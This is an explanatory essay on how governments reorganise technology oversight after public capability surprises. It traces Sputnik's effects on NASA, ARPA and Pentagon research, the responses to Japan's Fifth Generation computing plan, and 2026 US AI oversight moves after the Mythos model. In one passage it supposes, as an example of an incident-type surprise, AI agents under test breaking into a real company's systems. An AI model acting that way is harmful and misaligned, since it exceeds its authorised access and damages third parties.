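# How governments reorganise AI oversight after a public capability surprise

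## What is a capability surprise, and what does centralising oversight mean?

A capability surprise is a sudden public demonstration of a capability, either a rival's or an entirely new one, that officials had not prepared for. The usual example is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Many writers on technology policy believe that such a shock moves authority over the technology towards the centre of government. The Defense Science Board (2009), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reflects this belief in a table of historical surprises, which lists the space agency NASA, the defence research agency DARPA and the NRO, which runs American spy satellites, as the "result" of Sputnik. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, describes a similar change in the oversight of artificial intelligence. In his account, Claude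 Mythos, a model that the company Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, led a government that had let firms release their models freely to run "an ad hoc licensing regime".

This belief combines three separate claims: that a surprise centralises authority, that the centralisation lasts, and that the threat behind it was real. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A government can seize a power and give it back within weeks, or keep an agency for decades even though it founded the agency on a mistaken intelligence estimate. An intelligence estimate is a formal government judgement of what a rival has or will soon have. In the United States, the main form is the National Intelligence Estimate.

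A focusing event is a sudden, rare and widely seen event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. The ratchet effect is the claimed tendency of government powers to grow in a crisis and then shrink only part of the way back. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports.

### Four kinds of surprise

Capability surprises can come from different sources. A rival can demonstrate a new capability, as the Soviet Union did in 1957, or announce a plan to develop one, as Japan did in the early 1980s when it set out to build a new generation of computers. A domestic company can also demonstrate one, as Anthropic did with Mythos. An incident can reveal a capability that nobody meant to show, for instance when AI agents under test break into a real company's systems.

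The announced plan fits the definition poorly because a plan shows an intention and perhaps a budget, but no capability. It is worth including because it isolates the effect of fear, since officials who reorganise after only a plan cannot be responding to a working machine.

Defence researchers sort surprises by cause instead. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, adopts four types from the Defense Intelligence Agency: a scientific breakthrough (stealth aircraft), a secret advance that comes to light (the British machine that broke the German Enigma code), progress faster than anyone expected (British radar in 1940), and a new use for existing equipment (the German tank divisions of the same year). These types help planners who want to prevent the next surprise, but for a study of oversight, who holds the capability matters more because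 it determines what a government can do. Washington could not license a Soviet satellite, so it could only build its own or keep useful goods out of Soviet hands. A government can use domestic law to inspect a domestic company, delay it or forbid it to sell. A rival's demonstration would therefore probably lead mostly to spending and new programmes, and a domestic company's to more control. This is a guess based on what governments can do in each case, and the historical cases may not support it.

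### Officials are surprised, specialists less so

The National Academies define surprise as "a mismatch between what is expected and what is experienced". The definition doesn't specify whose expectations count, which matters because some specialist has usually seen the event coming. The Defense Science Board reviewed eighteen cases, from Pearl Harbor to China's anti-satellite test, and concluded that in nearly every one "the event had been foreseen by someone, somewhere". Sputnik fits this pattern, since both superpowers had announced that they meant to orbit a satellite, according to *Tech-Politik*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS.

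The board's finding deserves some caution because its members started from surprises that had already happened and looked back for warnings, and among hundreds of forecasts one will nearly always match. The board partly concedes this by separating "known" surprises, where the evidence was clear and the government failed to prepare, from "surprising" ones, where the right warning was hidden among many others that looked just as plausible. Its example of a clear warning that met a slow response is the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 about the danger of a German weapon, Roosevelt allotted $6,000 a year to study it, and the board estimates that the country lost two years.

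A capability surprise mostly changes what voters and officials pay attention to, and has much less effect on what experts know. If experts had foreseen the capability but nobody had the job of picking out the warnings that deserved action, then it is sensible to centralise oversight by giving that job to someone near the top, and a reorganisation after a surprise need not be a panic. The Defense Science Board reasoned this way. It described itself as normally reluctant to recommend new organisations, but it recommended two, one of them an office to bring warnings and options to the Defense Department's senior leaders.

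### Four directions in which authority can move

Centralisation means a shift of decisions about a technology towards fewer and higher authorities. Decisions can travel in four directions. The examples are invented.

- Up to the chief executive: a president takes the approval of new AI models away from a cabinet department and gives it to an adviser in the White House.
- Sideways to security agencies: a civilian laboratory hands its model tests over to an intelligence service.
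- From states to the national government: a national law replaces the AI safety rules of twelve states with a single rule.
- From firms to government: a company that used to choose its own launch dates must wait for an official's signature.

The sideways move is the least obvious case of centralisation, since the number of bodies that decide may stay the same. It counts because security agencies work in secret, so fewer people can see a decision or contest it. Part of Rinehart's complaint about 2026 is that standards were "devised in secret".

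A single change can also make oversight more central in one direction and less central in another. If a national law voids the rules of twelve states and puts nothing in their place, authority moves from the states to the national government, but also from government to firms. Whether oversight has become more central depends on which movement one counts, so it is safer to report the directions separately than to give a single verdict.

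### The American bodies

Most of the events of 2026 involve a handful of US agencies.

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and standards, for AI among many other things.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tests AI models by agreement with the companies that make them.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
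- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power grids, hospitals and the like.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, decides which goods and technologies need a licence to leave the country and who gets one.
- The Director of National Intelligence leads the country's intelligence agencies as a group and advises the president.

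CAISI has changed its name twice. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its latest name. The second change followed a presidential order of September 2026 that told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order gives the new term the old legal definition for now, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains, so the new name is not evidence of a change in powers.

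An earlier order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is a real sideways move. It concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models when they are released. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets the director of the NSA decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their skill at cyberattack and defence. The director must consult others, including the head of CISA, but the decision is his. CAISI keeps its own, unclassified evaluations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the research staff of Congress, notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, which makes the power to decide which models are covered more valuable.

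### Oversight and promotion

Oversight is the power to inspect, test, condition or stop a technology. Promotion is funding it or encouraging its use. The two are easy to confuse after a surprise, because a government that founds a new agency appears to have taken charge, even though the agency may only spend money. The National Science Foundation, for example, calls itself "a major federal funder" of research in the field on its page NSF's *Super Intelligence*, and a researcher who dislikes its priorities can look for money elsewhere. NASA, DARPA and the NRO also build, fund or operate technology. The Defense Science Board's table row therefore shows that new organisations followed Sputnik, but not that the government took control of anyone else's technology.

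Spending can grow even as decisions become less centralised. CSIS describes how federal defence contracts paid for much of what became Silicon Valley, through Stanford University and local subcontractors, with no central manager. Soviet planners centralised both the money and the decisions. In the 1960s they chose to copy an IBM computer instead of pursuing several lines of their own, which according to CSIS crippled Soviet computing.

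The line between oversight and promotion is somewhat blurred, since money can come with conditions. In the early 1950s senior members of Congress resisted the National Science Foundation's role in education as a "federal takeover" of local schools. The foundation had little to offer beyond grants, but the members worried about what grants might lead to. As a workable test, an agency oversees a project if its refusal would force the project to stop or change, and promotes it if the project would go ahead without the agency's help.

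By that test, CAISI is only partly an oversight body. It can test models, but only under voluntary agreements, and a bad result does not by itself halt a release. NIST also charges it with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is promotion. NIST's consortium of outside partners, which began in 2024 with about 200 members from industry, has also moved toward promotion. It dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2026, and The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reports that its stated focus is now innovation and adoption. Its six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation, so the change is one of emphasis.

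### Legal instruments, from statute to phone call

A government can move authority with instruments of very different weight. The table ranks five American ones by legal strength, the strongest first.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Anyone within its terms, including companies and states | A new act of Congress, or a court that strikes it down |
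| Executive order | Federal agencies; others only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power | A later president's signature |
| Company-specific letter | One company, for the items the letter names | A decision by the department that sent it |
| Task force | Nobody; it can only recommend | Nothing, if its term runs out |
| Informal request | Nobody, in law | An official stops asking |

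An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Its attraction is speed. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), explains that the president need not wait for Congress to legislate or for an agency to write a rule. An order ranks below a statute because, as the CRS's *Executive Orders* states, an order that contradicts the law generally has no effect. It is also easy to reverse. Presidents Clinton, Bush and Obama each used an order to overturn a predecessor's position on the same policy, in 1993, 2001 and 2009, according to the CRS. President Biden's main AI order, issued in October 2023, lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office.

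The "is-informed" letter, which BIS sends to tell a company that a named export now needs a licence, is the least familiar of the five. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which the item may have been free of controls until the letter arrived, and BIS may write to a few firms before it issues a general rule, as it did with chip companies in 2022. The lawyer in the title complained that such letters do not treat every company equally. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) lists three other notices that BIS sends to exporters, among them "red flag" letters. An is-informed letter is as binding as law for the company that receives it, yet the department can withdraw it without consulting anybody. Restrictions on a single firm can be imposed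 and lifted quickly. According to Rinehart, the Commerce Department restricted exports of Mythos and a sister model on 12 June 2026 and lifted the restriction on 30 June.

A task force ranks near the bottom because it makes no decisions. President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to produce recommendations, though the White House may extend it or pass its work to another body, according to TechRadar. Weak instruments sometimes last, however. The AI Safety Institute set up a group called TRAINS, in which several agencies jointly test AI for national security risks. Although the institute was renamed and the administration changed, the group had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026, by NIST's count. A successor may keep an arrangement that is easy to reverse, either because it is useful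 or because nobody bothers to undo it.

An instrument's legal rank is also a poor guide to how much pressure it puts on companies while it is in force. The June 2026 order lets companies decline the government's review of their models, a 30-day window before release to trusted partners such as infrastructure companies. The Congressional Research Service treats the review as truly voluntary and warns of gaps in coverage if big developers stay out. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, puts more weight on the system the order sets up behind the voluntary review. Both readings can be right. A company can easily refuse a request from an official who has no other power, but refusing is much harder when that official's colleague can send a letter that stops exports.

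*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) refers readers to an analysis by Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein whose title describes the extreme case, "AI Governance by Phone Call". A phone call ranks last in the table but can still change what a company does. This kind of authority is the hardest to measure because a call leaves no text for a court to review or a later president to revoke.

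## What did Sputnik change in American government?

In the summer of 1957 the United States already had most of what a space programme needs, but it was divided among several organisations. The Army, the Navy and the Air Force each had rockets. The Navy ran Vanguard, a project to orbit a small scientific satellite during the International Geophysical Year. The Air Force, which had studied reconnaissance satellites since 1946, was developing one called WS-117L. A civilian body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), did research on flight. President Eisenhower could consult scientists only indirectly, through a committee in the Office of Defense Mobilization.

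The United States was second to launch a satellite partly by choice. Bowen (1964), in *An Air Force History of Space Activities, 1945-1959*, recounts that officials turned down an Army satellite proposal in 1955 and later refused the Army permission to launch one, because they wanted to save money and, for diplomatic reasons, keep soldiers out of space. Brust (2022) writes in *Masters of Controlled Chaos* that Wernher von Braun's Army team fired a rocket in September 1956 that could have put a satellite into orbit, but the team was allowed only to test how a warhead's casing would survive re-entry. Bowen wrote for the Air Force, whose own space plans had suffered under the same policy, so he had a motive to blame it. But his account is supported by the fact that the Army launched a satellite within 84 days of getting permission.

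Eisenhower had warnings before Sputnik. According to the history that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, commissioned in the 1970s, he received an intelligence estimate in November 1956 that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a satellite after November 1957. Sputnik launched about a month before that date. In 1955 a senior Pentagon official, Donald Quarles, had told him that the first country in orbit would gain considerable prestige.

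### From Sputnik to Explorer

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a 184-pound sphere, on 4 October 1957. Five days later Eisenhower assured reporters that it did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Neil McElroy, who became Secretary of Defense that day, later told senators that he had been "very much surprised", and that he would have been less so if he had seen the intelligence. Sputnik 2, which weighed 1,120 pounds and carried a dog, followed on 3 November. Its weight worried officials because a rocket that could lift so much could probably also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent.

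The American response made matters worse. The Navy had planned a Vanguard test for late 1957 that was not meant to reach orbit. After Sputnik, Bowen writes, officials changed the test's aim and advertised the vehicle as a satellite. On 6 December it burst into flames two seconds after launch, in front of the press, and newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik". The Army's Explorer I reached orbit on 31 January 1958.

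How frightened Americans were by Sputnik, and how soon, is less certain than the usual story suggests. Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, has given two different accounts. Van Atta, in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, quotes an essay in which Launius wrote that only the word "hysteria" began to capture the mood on 5 October. In Popular Science's *NASA almost never came to be*, Launius cites opinion research from the first two or three days and says that most people were excited, not scared, and that the fear came after politicians had made the satellite an issue. The second account is the better guide to general public opinion because it rests on surveys. Wilkinson, however, finds in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* that within 48 hours newspapers were presenting Sputnik as proof of Soviet missile superiority.

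Eisenhower found it hard to answer his critics because he knew much more about Soviet and American missiles than he could say in public. On 21 October, the magazine *Aviation Week* revealed that American radars in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for two years. Readers learned that the government had known about the danger and kept quiet, which made Eisenhower's calm look like complacency. Wilkinson thinks his calm was well justified in hindsight, and cites a December 1957 report in which Eisenhower's science adviser called American missile progress "impressive" and attributed the Soviet lead to an earlier start.

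Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, led the political pressure. Charles Brewton, a Democratic aide, thought Sputnik was an issue that could "clobber the Republicans" and make Johnson president. Johnson opened hearings in late November and warned that whoever dominated space might one day control the weather and the tides. Eisenhower had a mild stroke on 25 November, which hurt his image as a man in command, and his approval rating fell to 49 per cent from 79 per cent a year earlier. Popular Science describes what followed as a capitulation to the Democrats. That is plausible for NASA, which Eisenhower had thought unnecessary, but he had wanted the changes at the Pentagon for years.

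### A science adviser in the White House

On 15 October Eisenhower met the scientists of the Office of Defense Mobilization's committee, who told him he needed regular scientific advice close at hand, and he agreed. In a broadcast on 7 November he named James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his Special Assistant for Science and Technology. The existing committee soon became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC).

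Neither the adviser nor the committee could give orders. Eisenhower asked Killian to follow up on the scientific improvement of defence and keep rivalry between the services from harming it, but McElroy admitted that he did not know what authority Killian had. In practice Killian's power came from his access to Eisenhower, who now had technical advice from people outside the services and no longer had to rely on generals as his only experts. The committee's paper of 26 March 1958 set out why the country should explore space and accepted that part of the programme would be military. It was the first high-level sign of what the policy would be. A week later Eisenhower asked Congress for a civilian space agency.

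This change moved advice, more than decisions, up to the president. It was also the least durable of the changes. PSAC's influence depended on the president's interest, and Richard Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. Congress re-established a science office in the White House three years later, this time by statute.

### ARPA and the fight with the services

McElroy wanted one agency to run the military's satellites and its research on missile defence, but the Army, Navy and Air Force each wanted space for itself. According to ARPA's commissioned history, Army officers described the moon as "the high ground" that the Army should take, and the Navy argued that space above the oceans was an extension of the sea. If McElroy had chosen one service, the other two would have fought the decision, so he decided to move control from all three to a new agency under his own office.

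The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, objected on 25 November to an office with power to develop weapons and sign contracts, though they could accept one that set policy. McElroy overruled them with Eisenhower's support. McElroy's lawyer had told him that he could create the agency without new legislation. Congress disputed this, but McElroy set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958 without waiting for the argument to end. Congress supplied the authority five days later. It allowed the Secretary to pursue advanced weapons research indefinitely but advanced space projects for only one year, which gave Congress time to decide who should run them in the long term.

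The change affected the armed services before ARPA existed. On 10 December 1957 the Air Force announced a Directorate of Astronautics. McElroy's office thought this was a grab for publicity and applied what Bowen calls strong pressure, "verbal rather than written", and the Air Force cancelled the directorate after three days. The Air Force was allowed to create the office the following July, but had to call it the Directorate of Advanced Technology because the Pentagon's leaders considered "astronautics" an unsuitable word for soldiers. So an informal request, the weakest instrument in law, was enough to close an office in a service that depended on the same people for money.

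For eight months ARPA directed almost all American space projects, including scientific satellites with no military purpose. The military services still did most of the work, under contract to ARPA. ARPA decided which projects went ahead and who carried them out, and its authority was real in the sense that it could stop a project by refusing it.

ARPA soon lost control of the space programs. NASA took over the civilian projects in October 1958, and during 1959 a new, more senior Pentagon official gained authority over military space research. In September 1959, less than two years after Sputnik, McElroy returned much of the work he had taken from the services to one of them, the Air Force. The Air Force would now develop and launch all the Defense Department's space boosters and manage its main reconnaissance and early-warning satellites.

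ARPA's budget fell from about $500 million in fiscal year 1959, most of it for space, to just over $200 million by 1961, according to the agency's commissioned history. It rose to nearly $300 million in the mid-1960s, then settled near $200 million and stayed there until at least 1976. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which reduced the budget's real value further.

Yet ARPA survived the loss of its space projects. Van Atta reports that Herbert York, its first chief scientist, thought the agency was better off because their departure "left room for all the other things", including the internet. ARPA took on missile defence, the detection of nuclear tests and, from the early 1960s, research on computing and for the war in Vietnam. In 1972 it became a "Defense Agency" and was renamed DARPA. The anniversary volume *DARPA* describes how its directors had rebuilt it by the mid-1970s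 around kinds of technology instead of assigned missions. DARPA now mostly funds risky research that others may take up or ignore. The agency had lost the authority that McElroy created it to hold by the end of 1959, so its survival should not count as a success for lasting centralisation.

### The 1958 defence reorganisation

The Director of Defense Research and Engineering took over that authority. Eisenhower asked Congress for the post in April 1958, and the Defense Reorganization Act created it in August. York left ARPA to become the first director that December.

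He replaced an Assistant Secretary whom the services had felt free to ignore. One earlier holder of that job testified that the military departments had refused to give him information about their projects. Eisenhower had already tried to solve the problem by promoting William Holaday to Director of Guided Missiles, supposedly with the Secretary's full authority over missiles. McElroy then said that Holaday could not direct the services' work, and members of Congress asked how he could be a director without that power.

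The 1958 act defined the new director's powers more precisely. It made him the Secretary's main adviser on scientific and technical matters and put him in charge of supervising all research and engineering in the department. He could also control, assign or reassign any activity that the Secretary thought needed central management. The Army, the Navy and the Air Force kept their laboratories and contractors but no longer had sole control of their research programmes.

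Of all the changes after Sputnik, this one comes closest to oversight in the strict sense, and it applied only within government. The director had power over colonels and their projects, but private companies did not need his permission to build or sell anything they could freely build or sell before.

The director also supervised ARPA. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* attributes this to the military services' objections to ARPA reporting directly to the Secretary. That may be part of the reason, but Eisenhower's request to Congress had listed ARPA among the bodies the director would supervise. Eisenhower seems to have wanted a single line of command over military research, including ARPA's.

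The post kept its power for a long time. In the late 1960s the director, John Foster, made ARPA hand the core of its missile-defence programme to the Army, although some ARPA managers protested. An expert panel then proposed abolishing his office and giving much of the department's early research to ARPA, but the department rejected the idea. In 1977, twenty years after the Sputnik alarm that led to the office's creation, Congress raised the director's rank to under secretary.

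### NASA and the division of space

According to Bowen, congressional committees in the spring of 1958 considered giving the whole space programme to the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission or a new department of science. The Atomic Energy Commission lobbied hard for the job. Any of these more centralised designs would have put civil and military space under a single organisation.

Eisenhower instead asked for civilian and military space work to be split, and Congress wrote the split into law. The National Aeronautics and Space Act, which he signed on 29 July 1958, made a civilian agency responsible for American activities in space, except those "primarily associated" with weapons, military operations or defence. Those activities, and the research they required, stayed with the Pentagon. The two sides could take disputes to the president, who had the final say.

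NASA, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration, began work on 1 October. It was formed mostly from existing organisations and projects. It absorbed NACA, including its staff and laboratories, and took over projects that ARPA had been running, many of which the services had conceived. The Air Force lost the most, and its officers complained that NASA was taking work they considered essential to their mission.

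Authority moved sideways, in the sense used earlier, away from the security agencies. The scientists who testified wanted this because they thought space too important to entrust to a purely military programme. Eisenhower also had a diplomatic reason, since he had presented the country's purposes in space as peaceful. The Pentagon's witnesses accepted a civilian agency provided the Pentagon could still do its own basic research. Congress agreed, writing in its report on the bill that neither side should be able to "preempt a field of activity" and shut the other out, so it intended some of the overlap.

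They did create two bodies to limit it. A council that included the president, the secretaries of State and Defense and the head of NASA would advise on policy, and a Civilian-Military Liaison Committee would keep the two programmes in touch. The committee had nine members, and the Air Force tried hard to have one of its generals made chairman. The post went instead to Holaday, who had lacked authority as director. NASA and the Pentagon then ignored the committee and dealt with each other directly, and Bowen writes that its history "can be largely ignored".

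Bowen recalls that in October 1957 critics demanded a simpler organisation for missiles and space. A year later, he writes, the missile organisation was no simpler, the military space organisation was more complicated, and there was now a civilian space organisation too. He had the Air Force's grievances in mind, but the number of bodies supports his view. By the end of 1958, a satellite project might concern one of the armed services, ARPA, the new research director, NASA, the liaison committee, the space council and the president's science adviser.

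NASA has outlasted nearly all of them. It grew enormously under President Kennedy, who gave it the task of landing people on the moon, and it still runs the civilian space programme. The division between civil and military space programmes has lasted just as long, and so has the duplication that came with it. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, tried to remove the overlaps, with limited success.

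### The education act and the money

The National Defense Education Act of 1958, usually listed with NASA and ARPA, promoted education rather than establishing oversight. It funded loans to students, with a preference for those who did well in mathematics, science or engineering, and paid for improvements in teaching. It also barred federal officials from controlling what schools taught or whom they employed, which addressed the long-standing fear of a federal takeover of local schools.

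The loans changed names more than once, eventually becoming the federal Perkins loans, and continued until Congress let the program lapse in 2017.

Sputnik's most visible effect on the government as a whole was increased spending. Brust reports that Eisenhower asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion for missiles and early-warning systems. According to ARPA's commissioned history, federal spending on research and development rose more sharply, and for longer, after Sputnik than during the Second World War or the Korean War. Some of that growth came from later decisions, above all the moon programme. Still, the government found it easier to pay for more research than to agree on who should direct it.

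### What would have happened anyway

Much of the 1958 reform programme predated Sputnik. Congress had reorganised the Defense Department in 1949 and 1953, each time to strengthen the Secretary against the services, and Eisenhower had argued for a single unified service before the department existed. In 1954 a House subcommittee proposed that the Secretary's office run its own basic research programme, which ARPA's historians describe as an ARPA on paper. The services had set up fast-moving missile agencies between 1954 and 1956. Killian told the Senate in 1956 that modern weapons had outgrown the old division of work between the services, and that the country needed more scientists and more basic research. In May 1957 the US Chamber of Commerce called for putting all military research under the Secretary.

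Officials thus had a set of proposals ready when Sputnik was launched, and a president who agreed with most of them. They would probably have gained more control over military research within a few years even without Sputnik. But the 1954 proposal had sat unused for three years, and the services had defeated or evaded every weaker attempt to coordinate them. According to the commissioned history, it took Sputnik "to uncork ARPA", and the speed of events supports that conclusion. McElroy went from a first idea to a working agency in about four months, against the united advice of the Joint Chiefs.

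NASA had less support before Sputnik than the Pentagon reforms did. Launius told Popular Science that without the pressure from Johnson and his allies the agency would "probably not" have come into being, "at least not yet". The country would still have gone into space, he thought, but probably not under a separate civilian agency with no military role. Eisenhower believed that he already had a reasonable space programme and saw no need for a new bureaucracy to run it. This is one historian's judgement, given in an interview, and nobody can test it, but it fits the record of what each side wanted before October 1957. Eisenhower had been trying to concentrate power in the Pentagon for years, so Sputnik mostly hastened that change. If Launius is right, the change that owes most to Sputnik is the creation of NASA, which divided authority over space between two agencies rather than concentrating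 it.

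## How did governments respond to Japan's computing plan and to AlphaGo?

Japan's government announced its Fifth Generation computer project in the autumn of 1981 and began work the next year. Engineers counted four earlier generations of computers by their parts, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips. The fifth would be defined by its ability to reason as well as calculate, but nobody had yet built such a machine. AlphaGo, by contrast, was a working program that beat two of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, but it posed no direct threat to any government.

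### What Japan promised

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which ran Japan's industrial policy, founded a research institute called ICOT for the project, and private companies also contributed money. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* gives "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the core of the plan. In logic programming, the method ICOT chose, a programmer writes down facts and rules instead of a list of steps, and the machine works out what follows. For example, given the rule that a shop must refund faulty goods and the fact that a certain kettle is faulty, the machine can conclude that the shop owes a refund. A useful system would need thousands of rules, and each conclusion could lead to others, so ICOT wanted to divide the work among many processors running in parallel, whereas most computers of the time did one thing after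 another.

ICOT committed to less than many foreigners thought. It divided the project into three stages, planned each stage only at the end of the previous one, and made the budget depend on results. Its favourite phrase, "knowledge information processing", did not imply any particular level of performance. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, wrote that the public had mistaken a broad vision for the project's final targets.

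### The alarm in Washington

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had visited Japan, and the writer Pamela McCorduck did much to spread the alarm. Their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* argued that Japan was about to dominate artificial intelligence, an American invention, without the United States noticing. Feigenbaum told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". He recommended DARPA, which had long funded his research, as one institution that could respond, and compared it to Japan's MITI.

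Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that other computer scientists derided Feigenbaum as "chicken little" but Congress believed him. They write that in April 1983 a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Cooper had asked for $50 million to start a new computing programme, and the staff member urged him to spend substantially more. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but withdrew its support before they finished, so they had little reason to flatter the agency.

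The worry had some basis. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade, and Michael Dertouzos, who directed a computer laboratory at MIT, feared they would also be first to turn American AI research into products. But Cooper and Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office, had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path.

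They used the threat anyway. Cooper later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," and said he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for the argument. This is unusually direct evidence of threat inflation because it comes from the official who did it. But when he said this, he probably knew how the Japanese project had ended, so he may have remembered more doubt than he felt in 1983.

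### A billion dollars for DARPA

Kahn suggested a large new computing programme to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was announcing its own. Roland and Shiman call the timing a coincidence. Kahn believed that recent advances in chips, parallel machines and AI were ready for use and that American universities had too little money to exploit them. His first written proposal, in September 1982, put the programme's cost at $648 million to $730 million over six years and justified the programme by competition with Japan. In the May 1983 version, the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the threat, but the three fields of research were the same.

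Cooper thought Congress would pay only for something it could picture, so he insisted on military uses. *Strategic Computing*, the plan DARPA issued in October 1983, opens with "critical problems in defense". The programme was to produce a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage a battle. President Reagan signed the bill that funded it on 8 December 1983. By 1993 DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, in addition to its existing computing budget.

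This money gave DARPA hardly any new authority over the technology. The agency chose which universities and companies to fund, and in 1984 Cooper moved control of the programme from Kahn's office to his own. Companies that took no DARPA money could still design whatever computers they liked.

Even DARPA's influence as a customer got it into trouble. It could evidently shape an industry through its purchases, but its political superiors did not want it to. Craig Fields, a later director, used agency funds to support an American firm that was courting Japanese investors. Competitors complained, and in April 1990 the George H. W. Bush administration, which believed government should leave such choices to the market, removed him. In 1993 congressional auditors found that DARPA had bought few parallel computers from anyone except Intel and Thinking Machines, which together held about two-thirds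 of the commercial market for them. The official who ran that part of the programme lost his job within months.

### Antitrust relief for companies

American companies organised their own response. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida, partly because of Dertouzos's warnings. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium in which researchers from competing firms would work together on chip packaging, software, computer architecture and computer-aided design. It opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies, each of which could choose what research to pay for. MCC spent $300 million over the next eight years. Many founding members were wary of government money because it came with red tape and interference.

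Companies that pool their research risk lawsuits under antitrust laws, which forbid competitors to collude. IBM and AT&T had recently faced the Justice Department in antitrust cases, and they declined to join. In 1984 Congress reduced the risk by cutting two-thirds of the damages that joint research ventures could owe in antitrust cases, and by 1991 more than 173 consortia had registered with the Commerce Department to gain this protection.

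This was the clearest change in American oversight to follow the Japanese announcement, and it weakened oversight by moving authority from government to firms. Members of Congress thought Japan's strength came from cooperation between its companies, so they removed an obstacle to cooperation at home by reducing the penalties that competitors might face for working together.

### Alvey and ESPRIT

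Britain first set up a committee under John Alvey, an executive at British Telecom. Ministers adopted its main proposals in April 1983, according to Hansard (1983), the record of parliamentary debates. The Alvey programme would cost about £350 million over five years. Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) reports that £200 million of this would come from the government and £150 million from industry. Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), by one of the programme's evaluators, describes it as still the largest British initiative of its kind.

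In *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, Keliher (1987) asked why Margaret Thatcher's government, which favoured competition and withdrawal from the market, had funded one of Britain's fastest-growing industries and paid rival firms to collaborate. Japan supplied much of the political justification. In a House of Lords debate, one speaker said that the launch of the Japanese programme had "marked a new epoch in IT" (Hansard, 1984).

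Under Alvey, the government paid half the cost of industrial work on condition that companies shared know-how with their project partners and licensed their results on reasonable terms to others in the programme. A new body, the Alvey Directorate, had approved 192 projects by July 1985, according to Hansard (1985). The conditions gave officials a real say in the research they funded, but a company that disliked them could stay out of the programme and carry on. Alvey was therefore a form of promotion, even though it had a new central office.

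In 1984 the European Community started its own programme, ESPRIT, which paid companies and universities from different member states to do research together. The first phase had a budget of about 1.5 billion European currency units, half of it from the Community. This centralised some decisions about research funding, moving them from national capitals to Brussels, but it gave Brussels no power to inspect or stop anyone's computers. Britain both ran Alvey and took part in ESPRIT, and The Scientist's *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project* describes a later committee's proposal to continue both.

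### What Japan had built by 1992

By 1992 ICOT had a working prototype made up of parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system to share work among them, and a language for writing parallel programs. Some programs ran dozens or hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. ICOT also showed systems for legal reasoning and for handling genetic data. It claimed to have the most powerful "symbol processing" in the world, meaning work with facts and rules rather than numbers.

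That was ICOT's own assessment, but Bibel, an outside scientist, also praised the technical achievements, especially the use of logic as a single basis for both machines and software. He put the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", though he thought that an unfair way to judge basic research and expected the results to bring benefits later. Watkins, drawing on a New York Times report of June 1992, adds that the project had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers. Oakley, who directed the British programme, writes in *Look Back in Alvey* that its impact was "less than optimal" but that it similarly left behind a pool of skilled people, as well as better links between companies and universities.

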